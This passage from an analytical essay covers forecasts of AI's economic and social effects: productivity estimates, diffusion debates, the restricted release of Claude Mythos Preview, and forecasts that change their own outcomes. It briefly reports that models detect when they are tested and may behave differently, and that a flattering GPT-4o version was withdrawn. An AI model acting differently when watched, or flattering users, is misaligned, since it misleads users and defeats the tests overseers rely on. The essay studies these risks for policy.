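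Counting finished work avoids the selection problem, but the amount of work may not reflect its value. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming a line of code is worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree. If AI writes longer programs for the same job, some of the additional code adds no value.

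### Productivity growth as a product of factors

Economists can combine savings on separate tasks into an estimate for the whole economy. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu uses a version of Hulten's theorem:

productivity growth = share of the economy in affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

Productivity here means total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Acemoglu's calculation has four steps:

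1. Tasks that AI could affect make up about 20% of the economy.
2. It will pay to use AI for about 23% of these within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of the economy.
3. AI saves 27% of the labour cost of a task. Labour is about 53.5% of the total cost, so the overall saving is 14.4%.
4. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%.

This is the total for ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. The next table varies three of the factors, one at a time and then all together.

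| Factor | Low | Acemoglu | High | Ten-year TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy AI could affect | 10% | 20% | 42% | 0.3% to 1.4% |
| Part of that share where AI pays within ten years | 10% | 23% | 50% | 0.3% to 1.4% |
| Labour cost saved on each task | 14% | 27% | 56% | 0.3% to 1.4% |
| All three together | | | | 0.07% to 6.3% |

The 42% comes from Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025). It is the share of jobs in which AI could automate at least half the activities, so it only roughly approximates a share of the economy. The 14% and 56% are the smallest and largest positive time savings in a list of trials that Anthropic compiled. The remaining low and high values are illustrative.

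Each of the three factors could be about half or double its estimate, so the highest result is 84 times the lowest. If the errors are independent, they are unlikely to all point the same way and will partly cancel. The result is then typically off by a factor of about 3.3, which gives a range of 0.2% to 2.2%. But the errors may well be related, because better models would probably raise all three factors at once.

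Other economists have put different numbers into the same formula. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, get a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's estimate, which is a similar figure but covers ten years. When they instead compare AI with earlier technological revolutions, they get 0.8 to 1.3 points a year. Conversable Economist's *How much will AI increase productivity* (2025) quotes an estimate that information technology added as much as 1 to 1.5 points a year in the United States in the decade from the mid-1990s.

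Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) gives a still higher figure of 1.8% a year for labour productivity, or about 1.1% for TFP. The company had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken with and without AI. The average time saving was about 80%. Anthropic then assumed that the whole American economy would adopt AI for all these tasks over ten years, and that models would not improve.

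Over ten years, Anthropic's TFP estimate is about 16 times Acemoglu's, mainly because its time savings per task are larger. Anthropic measures the gain on a task as the logarithm of the speed-up, so a task done in a fifth of the time counts as ln 5, or 1.61, six times Acemoglu's 0.27. Its estimate of an 18% rise in labour productivity over the ten years then implies that AI speeds up about 11% of all work by this amount, 2.4 times Acemoglu's share. The rest of the gap comes from Anthropic's slightly higher figure for labour's share of costs.

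The 80% saving is the weakest part of the estimate. It leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting Claude's work after the conversation, and most of the trials that Anthropic lists found much smaller savings. In a test on software tasks, Claude's estimates of task length predicted real times only moderately well, though developers' own estimates were only slightly better. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, the company later halved its estimate after counting the tasks at which Claude fails.

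All these calculations treat AI as a cheaper way to do existing tasks. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that this leaves out the most important effects, such as faster research, which it argues could double the rate of productivity growth. Models in which AI replaces nearly all labour give much larger effects. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) summarises a study by Korinek and Suh in which full automation within 20 years raises economic growth to about 18% a year and cuts wages by about 85%. Acemoglu's formula could not produce these results, whatever time savings were assumed. The disagreement is over whether AI will remain a tool for some tasks or become a substitute for workers in general.

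### The case for slow diffusion and the reply

Narayanan and Kapoor expect economic transformation to take decades, even if AI progress does not slow down. They argue that each stage between a new method and its widespread effects has its own speed limit, and that a better model removes only the first of these limits. They call AI a "normal" technology, but they also apply that term to electricity and the internet, so they are not predicting small effects.

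Electric motors are an example of such a limit. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, when they redesigned their factories so that each machine had its own motor and stood where it was most useful. A firm that gives its staff a chatbot may be making the same limited change. Reorganisation takes time because people have to learn new jobs, renegotiate contracts and settle who is responsible for mistakes. In medicine and other fields where errors can cause serious harm, they also need evidence before they change how they work. The Swedish screening trial needed two years of follow-up even though the software fitted into an existing programme.

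This argument survives any benchmark result, because it concerns what happens after a model has the ability.

The opposing argument is that general-purpose agents could be adopted faster than motors were. They use computers that firms already own and software that people already use, so a new model can reach every customer on the day of its release. Agents can also do some of the reorganising themselves, such as connecting old databases, writing procedures and training staff. New firms can build their work around agents from the start and take customers from firms that adapt slowly.

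Better agents will shorten the delay if firms are held back by a shortage of technical labour, but an agent that writes better software will not help much if the obstacle is disagreement over who loses a job or who pays for an error. Competition could push firms to settle such disputes, but competition is weak in public services and licensed trades.

### Revenue, use and employment in 2026

Adoption figures support the faster view. Bengio and colleagues report that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did, and that at least 700 million people used leading systems every week by early 2026. More than half the population used AI in some countries, but the share was probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Todd puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion in July 2026, which is very large for such young products but only about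 0.3% of American GDP.

AI use at work has already reached the level Acemoglu assumed, although the two figures measure different things. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, while Acemoglu expected it to affect 4.6% of the economy within ten years. Todd's figure counts a task even if the worker asked one question and saved no time, whereas Acemoglu counted only tasks where AI saves more than it costs. If AI saved 14.4% of the total cost of the tasks in Todd's figure, TFP would already be 0.8% higher, but a gain of that size over three years would be hard to distinguish from normal variation in productivity growth.

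According to Todd, no large effect of AI on employment or economic output had appeared by October 2026. National totals can hide job losses in some occupations when other industries grow. Layoff announcements are a poor guide to these losses because a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or may stop hiring graduates without announcing layoffs.

Fast adoption with little visible effect on the economy fits both views. Narayanan and Kapoor expect large gains only after firms reorganise, while their critics can say that capable agents have not been available for long enough. Productivity by industry would be a better test. If output per worker rises strongly within a few years in the industries that use agents most, the prediction that the gains will take decades will look wrong, at least for those industries. The critics' claim that agents can speed up reorganisation will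 look wrong if use keeps growing until 2030 without such a rise.

### The memory-chip shortage

AI also affects people who never use it. Data centres need large amounts of memory, and chip makers cannot build new factories quickly, so phone and computer makers have had to compete with AI companies for a limited supply. In 2026 the resulting shortage raised phone prices.

The increase matters most to people who can afford only a cheap phone. They are more likely to live in regions where few people use AI, so the shortage could slow AI's spread there. The growth of AI would cause this effect, and a forecast based on what models can do would miss it.

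It is unclear whether anyone forecast the shortage well in advance. AI Digest's survey for 2025 covered benchmarks, revenue, risk ratings and public concern, but not memory or consumer electronics. Companies had announced their data-centre plans and analysts track how much memory factories can produce, so someone who compared the two could have predicted a shortage without knowing anything about AI's abilities. The rise in phone prices would have been harder to predict because it also depended on how quickly chip makers expanded, which customers they favoured and how much of the extra cost phone makers passed on.

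## Preparing for effects that cannot be forecast

The Collingridge dilemma, which the technology policy researcher David Collingridge described in 1980, arises whenever forecasts of a technology's social effects fail. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they can't yet see what its effects will be. By the time the effects are visible, firms and households have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

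Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem for AI, which they call the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities change from month to month, while evidence about their social effects takes much longer to collect and a major law can take years to pass. A government that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm, but acting early may entrench a rule that does not work. Under some rules, for example, training compute determines which models need extra safety measures. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by using more compute when people run it, which these rules do not count.

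Evidence can also arrive within a year. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, Philip Fox notes that the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* discussed AI's cybersecurity risks in largely hypothetical terms, while the 2026 edition, which he helped write, covers real attacks.

Collingridge worried that society would come to depend on a technology before understanding its effects. The evidence dilemma also covers harm done while people wait for evidence, even if the technology is still easy to change. An AI model's release method affects how easy it is to change. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o within days because the model ran on computers it controlled, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its parameters.

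### What each method can reveal

Several methods either provide information about a technology's effects earlier or keep the technology easy to change for longer. Tests before release provide the earliest information. They can find dangerous abilities that testers have thought to look for, but they miss rare faults and many harms that depend on how people use a model. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers trained language models to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, and may then behave differently.

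A developer that releases a model to a few users first can see what they do with it while the model can still be changed. But the first users are seldom typical. Security firms testing a model that can hack, for example, will not behave like criminals. Some effects also appear only when a model is widely used. If thousands of applications in medicine, finance and education depend on the same model, one fault can disrupt them all at once, and a release to 1% of users would not show such a disruption.

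Randomised trials are the best way to find out whether a tool caused an effect, but they are slow. The Swedish mammogram trial needed two years of follow-up. Over two years, a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about a hundredfold, so people may have stopped using a general-purpose model by the time its trial ends. Trials also miss effects that reach both groups. A trial of chatbots could not have detected the rise in phone prices, because people with and without the chatbot paid the same for their phones.

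Monitoring after release can reveal uses that nobody tested. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. However, monitoring detects harm only after it has begun, and only in activity the developer can observe. A developer cannot tell from its logs whether a student learned anything from an answer, and nobody can monitor a downloaded model on a private computer.

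Scenario exercises can explore effects for which there are no data yet. CFG, a European think tank, built five scenarios, each with two possible endings, from two questions: whether AI progress will be fast or gradual, and whether one dominant actor or many competitors will lead it. To write *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play out decisions in an imagined crisis. They say that describing the whole course of events made them notice connections they had not considered. But a scenario cannot show how likely its events are, and a long story can be improbable even if every step is likely.

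In an if-then commitment, a developer names a dangerous capability, a test for it and the safeguards it will add once a model crosses a set threshold on the test, whenever that happens. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and several of these include such commitments. The frameworks differ in which risks they cover, where they put the thresholds and what happens when a model crosses one. They do not protect against effects for which nobody has set a threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that there is no established way to check a developer's decision that the remaining risk is acceptable.

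A threshold must also leave enough time to build safeguards. Suppose a company needs six months to build them and tests its models every three months. A model might fall just short of the threshold in one test, and its successor would be three months of progress past it by the next. The company should therefore set the threshold nine months of normal progress below the dangerous level. This margin is enough only if progress stays close to the trend.

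### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 16 years in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. Anthropic feared that attackers could use the same ability to break into important systems. It also expected other AI developers to catch up soon, so holding the model back could only delay that risk.

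Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, received access, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. In June it added about 150 organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this a differential access program, which is meant to give defenders a new ability before attackers have it.

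The restriction also made Anthropic's claims harder to check. Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model. Some outsiders did get access, including the AI Security Institute, whose *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

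The most thorough outside review of the public evidence, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), distinguishes finding flaws from exploiting them, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploitation, into an index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they had seen results for an early version of Mythos Preview or for nearly saturated benchmarks.

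The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations were probably also spending much more on the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

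The threshold in the earlier example would not give enough warning of a model seven months ahead of trend. At its first test, the model would be ten months past the threshold instead of three, which is a month beyond the dangerous level. The company could keep its commitment only by holding the model back until the safeguards were ready, which is roughly what Anthropic did.

General release came on 9 June, 63 days after the announcement, with a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5. The interval gave defenders time to find flaws but much less time to fix them. By 22 May, according to the first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which often rely on volunteers:

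| Stage reached by 22 May | Flaws in open-source projects |
|---|---|
| The model rated the flaw as serious | 6,202 |
| People had checked it | 1,752 |
| The check confirmed that it was real and serious | 1,094 |
| Maintainers had received a report, in some cases without a prior check | 530 |
| Maintainers had fixed it | 75 |

Only 14% of the reported flaws had a fix. Anthropic expected more fixes to follow and thought it had missed some. But several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. By convention, software developers get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it. If a developer learned of a flaw on the day of the announcement, those 90 days ended almost four weeks after Fable 5's release.

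Anthropic also used the interval to build safeguards. It doubled the number of staff working on them in the month before release, and trained classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours without finding a general way around these safeguards, although the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether 63 days was long enough. A week before the release, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built strong enough safeguards and knew of no other developer that had.

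On 12 June the US government restricted foreigners' access to Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, after learning of a reported way to bypass some of the safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. It restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models could do everything the report had shown. Anthropic has since promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), so companies were no longer the only ones deciding whether to restrict a release.

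The rush to fix software flaws may have caused outages. Within six days in November 2026, Microsoft 365 failed for almost 24 hours, American flights stopped for more than four hours, customers of two large banks could not get at their money, and the National Security Agency's classified network went down. *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that most of these failures happened while someone was changing or fixing a system. The number of software flaws published in 2026 had just passed 100,000, more than double the total for 2025. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) says the outages suggest that the hurry to install fixes is breaking things. More fixes mean more chances for one to go wrong, even if each is as safe as before.

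The known causes only partly support this explanation. Microsoft blamed a bug in a July update, but a contractor replacing copper wiring with fibre caused the halt in flights. Records of published flaws do not show which ones AI found, and the number that need urgent fixing has not grown much. If the explanation is right, tests of Mythos Preview could not have revealed the problem, because it depends on how thousands of technical departments handle a surge in updates.

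### Resilience and anticipation

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should deal with catastrophic risks from AI mainly through resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and recover. Examples include stronger power grids and hospitals, and public bodies that can respond to new threats. A hospital with tested backups can keep working after a cyberattack whether or not AI was involved, so its managers do not need to forecast when AI will reach a given level. They still need a rough idea of what could go wrong to know what to back up.

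Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. For instance, requiring a licence that only a few large companies could obtain might stop some dangerous projects, but it would also concentrate wealth and power.

People who expect very fast change doubt there will be time to recover. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. If it took five years, each year would bring as much change as 20 years do at the normal pace, and a law that took three years to pass would take effect after 60 years' worth of change. They expect a rapid series of decisions that would be hard to reverse, such as those about new weapons of mass destruction or the moral status of digital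 beings. They also argue that people cannot always leave such decisions for more capable AI to make later.

Which side is right about a particular effect depends on how quickly it becomes irreversible. Resilience is enough if

time to notice + time to respond < time until the damage is permanent.

The flattering version of GPT-4o probably met this condition for most users, because OpenAI withdrew it quickly. An engineered pandemic or an AI-assisted seizure of power might not meet it, in which case only measures taken beforehand would help. Slow diffusion makes the condition easier to meet for effects that depend on firms reorganising their work, such as job losses. It gives less protection against attackers, because they do not need to redesign factories or wait for regulatory approval.

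Software defenders can currently respond in time to some attacks but not others. Maintainers take two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw that Mythos Preview has found. Lichtenberg cites a median of 80 days from a flaw's publication to its first use in an attack, down from 120 days in 2025, which usually leaves time to install a fix. But when someone publishes code that demonstrates an attack, 88% of the attacks that use it come within 48 hours.

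Acting beforehand requires a forecast, though it can be a rough one. Let p be the probability of the harmful effect, L the loss it would cause, s the share of the loss that a measure would prevent and c the cost of the measure. The measure is worth taking if

p × s × L > c.

A precaution that costs 1 and would prevent half of a loss of 100 is worth taking if the probability of that loss is above 2%. Forecasters who put the probability at 5% and 60% should both support it. If the precaution costs 20, it is worth taking only if the probability is above 40%, so they should disagree. People with very different forecasts can therefore agree on cheap precautions, such as a system for reporting incidents, but the case for expensive ones depends much more on whose forecast is right.

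### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

Acting on a forecast can make it impossible to tell whether the forecast was right. In June 2026 Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that cyberattacks could become much more frequent if those companies released them without safeguards. It wanted organisations to strengthen their defences. If they do and attacks stay rare, that may be because the defences worked or because the danger was small all along.

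Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. For example, a forecast of rapid progress can attract the money that pays for that progress.

Let p be the probability a forecaster publishes and f(p) the true probability after people have reacted to it. The forecast is accurate only if f(p) = p. Suppose a major attack has a 40% chance if nobody prepares, and people prepare more when the published figure is higher, so that f(p) = 0.4 − 0.3p. A forecaster who publishes 40% lowers the true chance to 28%. Only a forecast of about 31% would still be accurate after publication.

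Sometimes no published probability would remain accurate once people responded to it. Suppose an attack has a 40% chance of happening if the government does nothing and a 10% chance if it takes protective measures. If the government acts only when the published probability is 30% or more, any forecast below 30% is too low, and any forecast of 30% or more is too high.

Ordinary scoring penalises the useful warning in this example. If the forecaster publishes 40% and the government acts, the expected Brier penalty is 0.18. A rival who foresaw the government's reaction and privately wrote down 10% would have an expected penalty of 0.09, even though the private forecast did not help to prevent anything.

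A forecaster can avoid some of this by publishing two conditional probabilities, 40% if the government does nothing and 10% if it acts, but can check only one of them against what happens. Researchers might estimate the other by comparing organisations that prepared with similar ones that did not. This would be difficult for Project Glasswing, because Anthropic chose partners for whom an attack could be unusually damaging.

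The problem of forecasts changing their own outcomes hardly affects predictions of training loss, since publishing one does not change how well a model predicts text. It is worst for social effects, where people who read a forecast can act to change what happens. *AI 2027* stated that its goal was predictive accuracy. *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario from the same group, the AI Futures Project, is a recommendation instead. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act to delay it until 2040. If governments follow the plan, nobody will be able to check whether superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030.
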